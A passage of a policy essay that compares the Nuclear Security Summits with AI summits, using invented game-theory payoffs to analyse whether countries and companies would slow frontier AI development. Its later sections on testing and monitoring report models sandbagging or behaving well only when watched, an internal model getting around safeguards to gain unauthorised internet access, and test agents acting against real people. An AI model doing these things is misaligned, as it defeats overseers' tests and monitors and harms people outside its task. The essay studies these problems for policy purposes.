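AI measures vary much more in cost. The figures below are invented for illustration. They assume that a disaster would cost $50 trillion, very roughly half the world's annual output, and that each measure would remove a tenth of the risk.

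| Measure | Assumed cost | Lowest probability at which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | $100 million | 0.002% |
| Independent testing of every frontier model | $5 billion | 0.1% |
| A long slowdown in frontier development | $1 trillion | 20% |

On these assumptions, a leader who puts the risk at 5%, the median researcher's estimate, would support incident reports and testing but oppose the slowdown. A leader who puts it at 25% would support all three. Leaders might therefore only need to agree on how severe the harm would be to support incident reports and testing, which are close to what the September signatories requested.

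The obvious objection is that $50 trillion is far too little for human extinction. If the loss were a hundred times greater, the threshold for the slowdown would fall from 20% to 0.2%, and most of the researchers who disagree about likelihood would be on the same side of it. This is a strong argument for anyone who accepts that the chance is at least a fraction of a percent. It has no effect on a leader who thinks the idea is a hoax, because someone who puts the probability at zero expects no loss, however large the damage would be.

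The calculation also measures the harm of slowing down in money. Trump speaks of losing to China as something the United States cannot accept, and a leader who thinks that way sees a possible catastrophe whether the country slows down or not. Even if he agrees with other leaders that extinction would be worse, he still has to judge which catastrophe is more likely.

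## Whether a country loses by acting first

The fear of losing to China has no close counterpart in nuclear materials security, because a government that guards its uranium better is somewhat safer whatever other governments do. When Mexico gave up the last of its highly enriched uranium (HEU) in 2012, no rival overtook it. Tobey describes the interests of countries at the nuclear summits as "coincident, not competitive". He contrasts this with arms control, trade and cuts in carbon emissions, where a government that acts alone may weaken its defences or its industries.

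A country gains from guarding its own sites even while a neighbour's reactor stands open, because thieves can't choose freely among all the sites in the world. They depend on an insider they know or a building they can reach, so every site that a government clears or guards properly takes away some of their chances. Holgate's statement that weapons material is only as secure as the weakest link therefore can't be taken literally. Better guards also protect the people living near a reactor from sabotage. Tobey accepts that a country would be safer still if every other country acted too.

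### A game in which acting always pays

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, makes Tobey's argument easier to check. Suppose two countries each hold badly guarded uranium. Securing its own uranium costs a country 1, in whatever units its leader uses to weigh money against safety. Doing so adds 3 to that country's safety and 2 to the other's, because terrorists might otherwise steal the uranium and use it there. These numbers, like those for AI below, are invented.

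If both countries act, each gets 3 from its own work and 2 from the other's, and gives up 1 by acting, for a net gain of 4. If only one acts, it ends with 2, and the other also gets 2. If neither acts, both get 0.

Each country does better by acting, whatever the other does. Acting raises its result from 2 to 4 if the other acts, and from 0 to 2 if the other does nothing. Each country also benefits when the other acts, which gives it a reason to encourage the other but not to wait.

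Voluntary pledges suited this situation. A leader could offer a house gift without asking for anything in return, and fifty countries did not have to negotiate a single set of duties. Broken promises also did limited damage. If a government announced an upgrade and never carried it out, other countries went without some extra safety, but they did not regret securing their own material.

Governments needed a summit to make them secure nuclear materials, even if doing so always benefited them, largely because they had neglected the problem. Tobey calls complacency the greatest threat to nuclear security and cites a survey by Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell in which security officials in many countries still thought nuclear theft or sabotage implausible. A summit deadline makes a government examine a problem it has neglected, but it does much less to move a leader who has already examined the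 problem and concluded that acting alone would hurt their country.

### When nuclear security was a favour

Some governments did not think they gained 3 from securing their uranium. Suppose a nonaligned state sees nuclear security as a favour to the West and values its own extra safety at only 0.5, while the cost is still 1 and the other country still gains 2. If it acts alone, it ends up with −0.5. If two states both think this way, each gets 1.5 when both act, but would get 2 by leaving the work to the other.

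The United States dealt with this partly by paying. If it covered most of the cost, so that the other country paid only 0.2, that country would gain 0.3 by acting alone, making it worthwhile again. American officials offered technical help before the summits, and a photograph with Obama added to the benefits. Much larger payments had gone to Russia. According to Tobey, the United States supplied 160 Russian border crossings with radiation detectors. It also bought nearly 400 tonnes of Russian HEU, diluted into reactor fuel that provided about 10% of American electricity. Countries' interests in nuclear security therefore coincided partly because one rich country was willing to pay.

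The companies and institutes that run nuclear sites have a weaker reason to act than their governments, because they pay for the guards while most of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. Holgate warns that nuclear security will remain fragile as long as operators see it as an "unpredictable externality to be resisted", and she wants governments to reward good practice. A regulator can also hold every operator in the country to the same standard, so that a careful one does not lose business to a careless one, but no regulator has that power over countries.

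### When restraint helps a rival

For AI, suppose that two countries are developing frontier models and that restraint means slowing down. When a country slows down, it loses 1 in delayed benefits, and each country gains 3 in safety because a disaster would reach both. A country that slows down alone also loses 4 because its rival gets ahead in business or military power. The table shows the results for two values of the rival's gain from that lead.

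| | Nuclear security | AI, if a lead is worth 4 | AI, if a lead is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries act | 4 each | 5 each | 5 each |
| Only one acts | 2 each | −2 for the restrained country, 7 for the racing one | −2 for the restrained country, 4 for the racing one |
| Neither acts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

If a lead is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gets it 7 instead of 5 against a restrained rival, and 0 instead of −2 against a racing one. Both therefore race and end with 0, although mutual restraint would have given them 5 each, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint gives little assurance, because each country would gain by breaking it even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

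If a lead is worth only 1, racing against a restrained rival brings 4, less than the 5 from mutual restraint. A country that trusts its rival will therefore hold back, but one that expects its rival to race will race too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. With these numbers, if *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 4*p*

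which means that *p* must be more than two-thirds.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. They think a country close to winning might provoke an attack on its data centres, lose control of its AI, or see a small group use that AI to seize power at home. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in nine.

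*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also arrives at a stag hunt, after raising the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation. Nobody has measured any of these payoffs. In the table, changing the value of a lead from 4 to 1 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, so the strength of such an argument depends on how accurately it estimates the value of winning.

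### How beliefs about harm change the game

The payoff of 3 that each side gets from restraint also depends on what leaders believe, because it represents the harm that slowing down might prevent. A leader who thinks the danger is small would choose a lower number, and one who fears extinction would choose a much higher one.

| What one country's restraint brings each side | If a lead is worth 4 | If a lead is worth 1 |
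|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both countries prefer a race | Both countries prefer a race |
| 3 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| 6 | Each holds back whatever the other does | Each holds back whatever the other does |

The dispute about AI's harm is therefore partly a dispute about which game countries are playing. A president who considers the risk a hoax would refuse mutual restraint even if inspectors could guarantee China's compliance, since he would expect to lose 1 and gain nothing. A president who accepts some risk might badly want that guarantee. One who puts the benefit at 6 would slow down even without the guarantee.

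The pattern is similar in more detailed models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player scores more in every round by developing unsafely than by developing safely. Over a whole race, two safe players can expect 59 points each and two unsafe players 68 each, ignoring the risk of disaster. If the unsafe players have a chance *p* of losing everything, their expected score falls to 68(1 − *p*). Once *p* exceeds about 13%, both players do better if both are safe, but each is still tempted to be unsafe in every round.

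Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At low risk, the firms race. At high risk, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can sustain a pattern in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. At intermediate risk, either pattern can last, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

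In their model, unlike in the simple game, the risk depends only on the more capable firm, so a firm that slows down while its rival races ahead makes nobody safer. Suppose the two countries get their combined 6 in safety only if both hold back. A country that holds back alone then ends with −5. A country that races against a restrained rival gets only its lead, worth 4, which is less than the 5 it would get from mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would therefore hold more easily than in the simple game, but a country would have to be more than five-sixths sure that its rival will hold back before trying it. Holding back alone to set an example would be a poor strategy, though a reliable agreement would work well.

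The two sides may also be unequal. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe a case in which the leading country fears a catastrophe and pauses, while the country behind sees a chance to overtake it and races. They find that the pressure to race is greatest when rivals are nearly level, which is roughly where Amodei places American and Chinese developers. They argue that growing fear of losing control could make a moratorium serve each country's own interest, though they accept that there seems to be little room for one today. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for such a ban.

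Whether a government holds back depends as much on what it believes about its rivals as on how dangerous it thinks AI is. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would go ahead despite the risk to humanity.

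### Why arms control needed inspectors

Nuclear weapons posed a problem much more like the AI game. A country that scrapped half its missiles while its rival kept all of them would be weaker, so neither wanted to go first without assurance that the other would do the same. Hatz reports an argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. By the same argument, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like.

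Inspections can provide assurance, but inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without seeing so much that they endanger the country's security. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists whose work Katzke and Futerman discuss, argue that this is why arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later found that the problem is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which are spread throughout the economy. AI fits that description, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about controlling the largest projects, because these need enormous data centres that other countries can see.

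Large data centres may be visible while the models inside them stay secret. Fudenberg and Koh examine what happens when a firm can hide its progress for a fixed time before releasing a model. A longer delay makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks its word can build a bigger lead before its rival finds out. Evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten that delay, which would make them useful even if they never stopped a model.

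Promises made at the nuclear summits needed much less checking than promises to slow AI development would. A leader could promise to convert a reactor without first knowing whether other leaders would keep their promises. A leader promising to slow AI development would need to know that about a rival, and would probably want the promise itself to state what the rival must do.

### What governments say and do about the race

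On 13 September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted a need for some regulation, without giving details, but also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. If he is right, a country that slowed down alone would give up both a valuable lead and some protection against those risks.

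Eleven days later Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI development should always remain under human control. The two governments then set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange planned for November. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps said both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also wanted to use AI to compete globally, which made strong joint action very difficult. Xi's statement is weak evidence about which game China thinks it is playing. A government in a prisoner's dilemma would also praise restraint, since it would want its rival to hold back.

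Export controls are better evidence, because the exporting country loses sales. The United States paid to improve security at Russian nuclear sites, yet for four years it has tried to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China. Helping a rival makes sense if its progress also helps your own country, while withholding chips makes sense mainly if its progress hurts you. Even people who want to cooperate with China on safety often support the controls. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to seek coordination with Beijing "while also holding the line on export controls".

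Amodei and Lifland both take the danger of losing control seriously, but they would respond differently. Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing. He would thus treat the contest as a trust dilemma until events proved otherwise. Amodei seems less willing to risk moving first, so people who agree on the harm would not necessarily agree on restraint.

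### What companies give up by slowing down

Companies have described the same pressure. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, one executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

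Anthropic's new policy doesn't quite fit a prisoner's dilemma, though. Williams and Freund explain that the company will adopt the stronger safeguards if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. A company in a true prisoner's dilemma would keep racing even after its rivals adopted them. The promise is still untested, and a company that only wanted to look responsible might make it too.

By the end of the year two companies had slowed down anyway. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic announced a delay in November, though no incident had prompted it. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

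It is less clear how much Anthropic lost by delaying. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. But Amodei is comparing the delay with the gap between companies, while Lifland is estimating when dangerous AI will arrive. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay, so the company may have lost much less than six weeks of progress.

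Lifland's estimate fits a game in which a country or company can do little good alone. Mexico ended the danger at one of its reactors when it gave up its highly enriched uranium. But if Anthropic postpones one training run, its own researchers and its rivals keep working. The delay may still be worthwhile as a signal, or if Anthropic uses the time to protect its model weights.

Anthropic's other experiment is to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that such a wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law would postpone it by only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a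 year or two. These forecasts come from a single model of a process nobody has observed, but they suggest that the steps companies now take would slow AI development much less than the companies say they want.

### Restraint that costs no lead

Some AI safety work resembles the nuclear game more closely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) sorts his proposals by who has to act together. Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own. Limits on the speed of development would need agreement among companies in democratic countries, with government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. The last step would also need authoritarian governments to take part. This order matches fairly closely how much each step would disadvantage whoever took it alone, since having an outside evaluator work at Anthropic doesn't give a rival a better model.

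Williams and Freund identify other inexpensive steps that Anthropic could have promised unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability level. A company can also protect its model weights from theft without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which helps it keep its lead.

Acting first may even bring an advantage. Amodei says recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that the companies they turned down become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have told them why. He calls this a "Race to the Top" but gives no figures, and he has an obvious interest in the idea. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, which gives the idea some support. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost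 about the same. That promise doesn't cover expensive safeguards, so a company that adopts those first has no assurance that anyone will follow.

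## Whether the remedy is known and lasts

A company that promises to match a rival's better safeguards has to be able to tell which safeguards are better. In nuclear security, specialists could mostly tell. Holgate's case for involving leaders rests on her claim that the prescription "was well understood" and only political will was missing. Political will isn't enough for frontier AI, because a leader who decides to make it safe still needs someone to explain how.

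### Removing and replacing the fuel

The simplest nuclear remedy is to take the material away. Governments agree who will receive it and who will pay, technicians pack it into shielded containers, and an armed escort accompanies it to a port or airport. Venezuela's RV-1 research reactor stopped running in 1991, but 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) remained there for decades. Once the governments cooperated, a team removed it less than six weeks after American specialists first visited the site, according to World Nuclear News' *Joint effort sees research reactor fuel removed from Venezuela*. The Venezuelan military guarded the road convoy, and a British company's ship carried the uranium to the United States. The long wait followed by a quick removal supports Holgate's claim.

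A reactor still in use needs replacement fuel before its old fuel can be removed. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less U-235 per gram, so the manufacturer typically packs more uranium into each fuel element. Engineers calculate whether the reactor will run safely on the new fuel, and the national regulator checks their work. The operator then unloads the old fuel, loads the new and tests the reactor at increasing power.

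Mexico's conversion of its TRIGA research reactor shows how a country carried out such a pledge. American and Mexican officials had discussed the conversion since the early 2000s, but Flores Callejas (2012), in *Main Activities Performed for TRIGA Reactor Core Conversion*, writes that work began in earnest only after the first Nuclear Security Summit. He was a manager at the institute that runs the reactor, and most of the dates below come from his account.

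| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 April 2010 | Mexico, the United States and Canada announce the project at the Washington summit |
| 7 June 2011 | The IAEA approves the agreement to exchange the fuel |
| 16 November 2011 | The reactor runs with HEU for the last time |
| 6–9 December 2011 | The first 85 of 125 LEU fuel elements arrive |
| 14 February 2012 | The 28 unused HEU elements leave, and the remaining LEU arrives |
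| 23 February 2012 | The 29 used HEU elements leave for the port of Veracruz |
| 16 March 2012 | The Mexican regulator authorises operation with the new fuel |
| 26–27 March 2012 | The three governments announce completion at the Seoul summit |
| 27 April 2012 | Tests end and normal operation begins |

Canada contributed C$5 million, according to the Government of Canada (2010), and the United States paid for the fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States to remove HEU from Mexico* (2011) reports that the exchange involved about 10.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 70%. This contained about 7.6 kilograms of U-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so the conversion is more impressive as a procedure than as a reduction in the world's risk.

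The regulator sent 63 requests for further information, and workers had to take one stuck graphite element out of the reactor in pieces, but the physics was predictable. Engineers calculated that the new core would need about 53.4 fuel elements to sustain a chain reaction. With 53 it fell just short, and with 54 it had slightly more than it needed.

Other pledges from 2010 progressed quickly. When the US-Korea Institute (2012) checked them before the Seoul summit, the only national commitment without evident progress was Kazakhstan's promise to "consider" a training centre. That wording gave Kazakh officials nothing definite to complete.

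The same procedure worked after the summits ended. Nigeria received LEU fuel from China at the end of October 2018, and its reactor reached full power after a month of testing. The old HEU went back to China in early December, according to the IAEA.

### What lasts and what decays

Once Mexico's HEU was gone, the country could have replaced it only by finding a foreign supplier or building an enrichment plant, and it had little reason to try because the reactor now ran on other fuel. In its progress report to the final summit four years later, Mexico still listed the conversion and said that the reactor would use only LEU targets to produce medical isotopes (Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report*). The physics of a bomb has not changed, so LEU that was unusable in one in 2012 is still unusable, and nobody has had to update the remedy.

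Security at a site that keeps its material is less permanent, because the work has to continue for as long as the material is there. Guards need training and equipment, and accountants need records good enough to show what is missing and where it went. Malin and Roth also recommend checks on insiders, protection against cyberattacks, and mock attacks to test the guards. In a peer review, foreign specialists examine a country's arrangements and suggest improvements.

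Complacency can undo security improvements without anyone deciding to weaken them. Tobey describes South Africa's first reaction to the break-in at its Pelindaba site as dismissive, although the country later strengthened security. He concludes that nobody can "solve" nuclear security once and for all.

How to guard nuclear materials was also less settled than Holgate suggests. The amended convention on physical protection requires governments to make national rules but sets no particular standard for them. Malin and Roth complain that the summits often picked "low-hanging fruit" and avoided harder discussions. The criticism is fair, but it also suggests that leaders achieved most where specialists could give them a finished plan.

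Even conversion had technical limits. According to Tobey, 74 civilian research reactors still used HEU in 2016, including some that were waiting for a denser LEU fuel. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (2012) reported on 26 March, the day the Seoul summit opened, that the United States would supply HEU to European countries while they worked on conversion.

### Testing a model that may recognise the test

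The most obvious order a leader could give on AI is to require companies to test frontier models before release. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, for example, or try to bypass its safeguards. If they find a dangerous ability, the company has a good reason to delay the release, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the testers may have missed something.

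Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second International AI Safety Report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it expects to be watched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes such behaviour as a major practical challenge for safety testing. People can hide uranium from nuclear inspectors, but the uranium itself doesn't change when it is inspected.

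Some testers also told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models before release, while computing costs rose and the models became harder to measure (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). A law could require a longer testing period, but that alone would not stop a model from recognising a test.

The tests can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and during a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, AI agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control over internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. By 1 October it could resume most of the work, according to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

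### Frameworks, monitors and training

A leader could instead require every frontier developer to follow a safety framework. Most frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments, under which a company applies stronger safeguards or stops if a model reaches a certain level of ability. In 2025, these commitments prompted several developers to add precautionary safeguards against biological weapons.

This shows that a framework can change what a company does, but not that the added protections work. Bengio and colleagues say it is uncertain how effective the frameworks are. The frameworks typically lack the numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power use, and there is no standard outside audit of whether companies follow them. A law could require audits and stop companies from rewriting their promises, but auditors would still need a reliable way to measure the danger.

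Monitoring begins once a model is running. A monitor, often another AI model, reads an agent's actions and sometimes the reasoning it writes out before acting. If something looks wrong, the monitor can block the action or alert a person. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of these methods as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Many of the conditions that make monitoring work are also weakening, some faster than researchers expected. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found this by tracking those conditions while testing frontier models before release, as reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. One known difficulty is that developers who train a model to write harmless-looking reasoning may teach it to hide what it is doing. Casper and Mindermann add that companies increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people may struggle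 to understand the oversight system.

Alignment training is meant to give a model good motives, or at least make it act as if it had them. Usually, people rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly. This makes models more helpful and less harmful, but people sometimes prefer flattery to accuracy. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku with the wrong number of syllables, and the model simply praises it. Raters also struggle to judge answers to questions beyond their expertise.

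Training a model to refuse dangerous requests also works only partly. Users can sometimes get a harmful answer by rewording a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Researchers have made such attacks less successful, but they still work relatively often. Taylor and colleagues state that "Alignment is not solved".

### The case for imperfect remedies

Developers don't have to rely on one safeguard. Bengio and colleagues compare a layered defence to the use of vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, none of which works perfectly alone. Suppose that training, a filter and a monitor each miss 10% of dangerous attempts. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only

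0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one attempt in a thousand. If the same attempts defeat all three, they will still miss one in ten. These figures are invented, but they show why independence matters. A model that can recognise when people are watching might deceive the testers and the monitor in the same way, whereas a clumsy criminal who gets past a filter may still be caught by the monitor. Layering therefore gives more confidence against ordinary misuse than against a model that deliberately hides its behaviour.

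For some harms, AI already fits Holgate's description. Casper and Mindermann write that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that companies need stronger incentives to use them. They consider the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse images comparatively mature, and think most of the remaining work is in common standards and adoption. A leader could order companies to use these methods without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

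Filtering a model's training data may be the nearest technical equivalent to changing a reactor's fuel. If developers remove material on dangerous biology before training, the model may never acquire the knowledge that a criminal would later try to extract. Casper and Mindermann describe careful filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an open-weight model. But filters make mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues find that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Developers also have to repeat the work for every new model, and a rival can train a model on unfiltered data.

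### Thirteen months between summits

The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much AI can change between summits. It tests AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took about 13 months, whereas the Nuclear Security Summits were at least 23 months apart.

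If leaders had agreed on safeguards in 2025, they would have had in mind agents that failed at almost every project, but by the following autumn they would have been applying the safeguards to an agent that succeeded at two in five. The index measures useful work rather than danger, and progress on other tasks may be slower.

Suppose leaders meeting in October 2025 had promised strict controls on any agent that scored above 25%, ten times the best result at the time. If they met every two years, the rule would have applied about 11 months before their next meeting, though they might have expected it to matter only in the distant future. The pledge would have taken effect as intended, but governments would have had to rely on controls that officials had designed before anyone had seen such an agent.

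Once most models score near the top of a named test, it also no longer shows which of them needs the most care. This problem affects existing promises, because xAI and Magic both tied thresholds in their frameworks to benchmarks, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a company knows which score will trigger an expensive safeguard, it has a reason to keep its model just below that score. Compute thresholds avoid some of these problems, but they also go out of date.

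Meeting more often would help. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues thought six to nine months between AI summits might make sense because the technology was advancing so fast, though they recognised this would be difficult for senior leaders. The gaps have instead grown, from under seven months between Bletchley and Seoul to about 12 between Paris and New Delhi, and Geneva is due to follow 16 months after New Delhi. If progress continues at near its recent pace, the models that leaders discuss in Geneva will differ greatly from those they knew in New Delhi.

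### Promising a process instead

Leaders could promise a process rather than a specific test. A government might pledge to have specialists examine every new frontier model with the best methods then available, share what they learn with other governments, and report serious incidents within a fixed time. This pledge would not become obsolete when a new model appeared. It would also be easier to keep than a promise that AI will be safe, because the government can hire the specialists and show what they have done.

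The AI summits have already produced processes of this kind. Governments set up the first national AI safety institutes around the time of Bletchley and later formed an international network with ten members. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has released testing software for others to use and agreed with Germany and Australia to work together on AI safety. It has also given governments evidence that doesn't come solely from the companies selling the models.

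Scientific cooperation has also crossed the main political divide, between the United States and China. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, although they took part as individuals. Casper and Mindermann argue that competitors give up little or nothing by agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of the resulting work. Such cooperation is therefore a more realistic subject for a joint pledge than a slowdown.

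The British institute's response to its testing accident is good evidence for incident reporting. It published an account in August, identified changes, and had completed the first phase of them by October. Other testers could learn from the mistake without repeating it. Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of such reporting elsewhere makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work.

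Even so, an institute can do its job well while the problem gets worse. In May 2026 the British institute warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee, and in December its researchers reported that many of the warning signs were growing stronger. Governments knew more about the problem but did not yet have a remedy. A leader at a nuclear summit could report that the uranium was gone, while a leader with an excellent testing institute might have to report that the newest models were more dangerous than the last ones.

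Nuclear history gives some support to starting with research. Specialists had to develop low-enriched fuels before any president could promise to use them, and Flores Callejas described Mexico's conversion at the 34th international meeting on the subject. AI summits may now be at the stage of funding such research. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a research reactor stays much the same during the years engineers spend designing its new fuel, while companies may replace AI models before researchers finish developing safeguards for them.

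## Whether the subject is narrow enough for one summit

Recent AI summits also have to cover jobs, energy use and access to chips, so research on safeguards would fill only a small part of the agenda. The nuclear summits kept largely to one subject for six years. Tobey calls their agenda "extremely narrow for any meeting of heads of state". G7 leaders usually discuss a wide range of economic and security issues, and NATO leaders cover all of their shared defence. When leaders meet on a more specialised subject, such as climate change, they usually want to conclude an important agreement, but the nuclear summits had no treaty to sign.

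The narrow agenda helped partly because the meetings were so large. If each head of delegation at the first summit had spoken for ten minutes, the speeches would have taken about eight hours. Most leaders also knew little about nuclear security, and officials could brief them on one technical subject more easily than on several. Leaders could announce something minor, like Algeria's master's course, but it had to concern nuclear security. They discussed other subjects in private side meetings.

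By the end, the same narrowness was wearing people out. Belgium's sherpa, Werner Bauwens, spoke of "summit fatigue" and compared the mood to that of tourists who have already seen the sights. He had prepared four summits with four different Belgian leaders, so the fatigue can't have been only the leaders'. It had probably spread among the officials, who had already done the easiest work. Tobey considers it complacent to think leaders had nothing left to do. Counts of new commitments in 2016 differ too widely to show how much the fatigue reduced the results.

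### What else leaders want from AI

Highly enriched uranium (HEU) suited a narrow agenda because few people used it. As Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb*, nuclear power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium. But research reactors have run on HEU, and some countries turn separated plutonium into power-station fuel, so they go too far in saying that making these materials has no peaceful purpose. Still, HEU had few civilian uses and most had a substitute, so a president could promise to remove it without affecting electricity prices or employment, and few ministers had reason to object.

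More than a billion people use AI, and nearly every minister has an interest in it. When leaders discussed it at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, they wanted different things, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Emmanuel Macron wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked the power of a handful of technology companies. South Korea's Lee Jae Myung worried that AI would deepen inequality.

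A similar division had appeared that summer in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI themselves) first. Most other groups put safety first. Tanner and colleagues also cite a UN scientific panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries together have only about 10%, which helps explain why governments prioritized capacity-building.

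### From "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact"

The AI summits began with a narrow agenda. Britain called the Bletchley meeting the AI Safety Summit and restricted it to the safety of the most advanced systems. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity. France then renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it five workstreams: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation, trust in AI, and global governance. Velasco notes in *The AI Summit Series* that safety was now only part of the trust workstream, and that the agenda covered ordinary AI systems as well as advanced ones. RUSI, a British defence institute, complained in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the meeting had "pivoted to boosterism".

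India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and organised it around seven "chakras", or themes. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) mentions at least one voluntary initiative or document produced under each theme.

| Theme | What the declaration offers |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
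| Secure and trusted AI | A collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of scientific institutions that pool research capacity |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for sharing knowledge about wider adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers and a handbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a handbook on infrastructure |

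The declaration does not use the word "safety". Its closest theme, on secure and trusted AI, refers to "industry-led voluntary measures" and doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophic harm.

Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, criticised the New Delhi summit as "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas" in *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published the day before the leaders' main session. It predicted that the summit would produce no meaningful agreement on international governance, and the voluntary declaration bears that out. Chatham House wanted experts and regional groups to work out solutions in smaller meetings first, and governments to adopt them more widely later. It also thought a global agreement had no chance without the United States and China. A smaller meeting does not by itself make those two governments more willing to agree.

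### The case for a crowded summit

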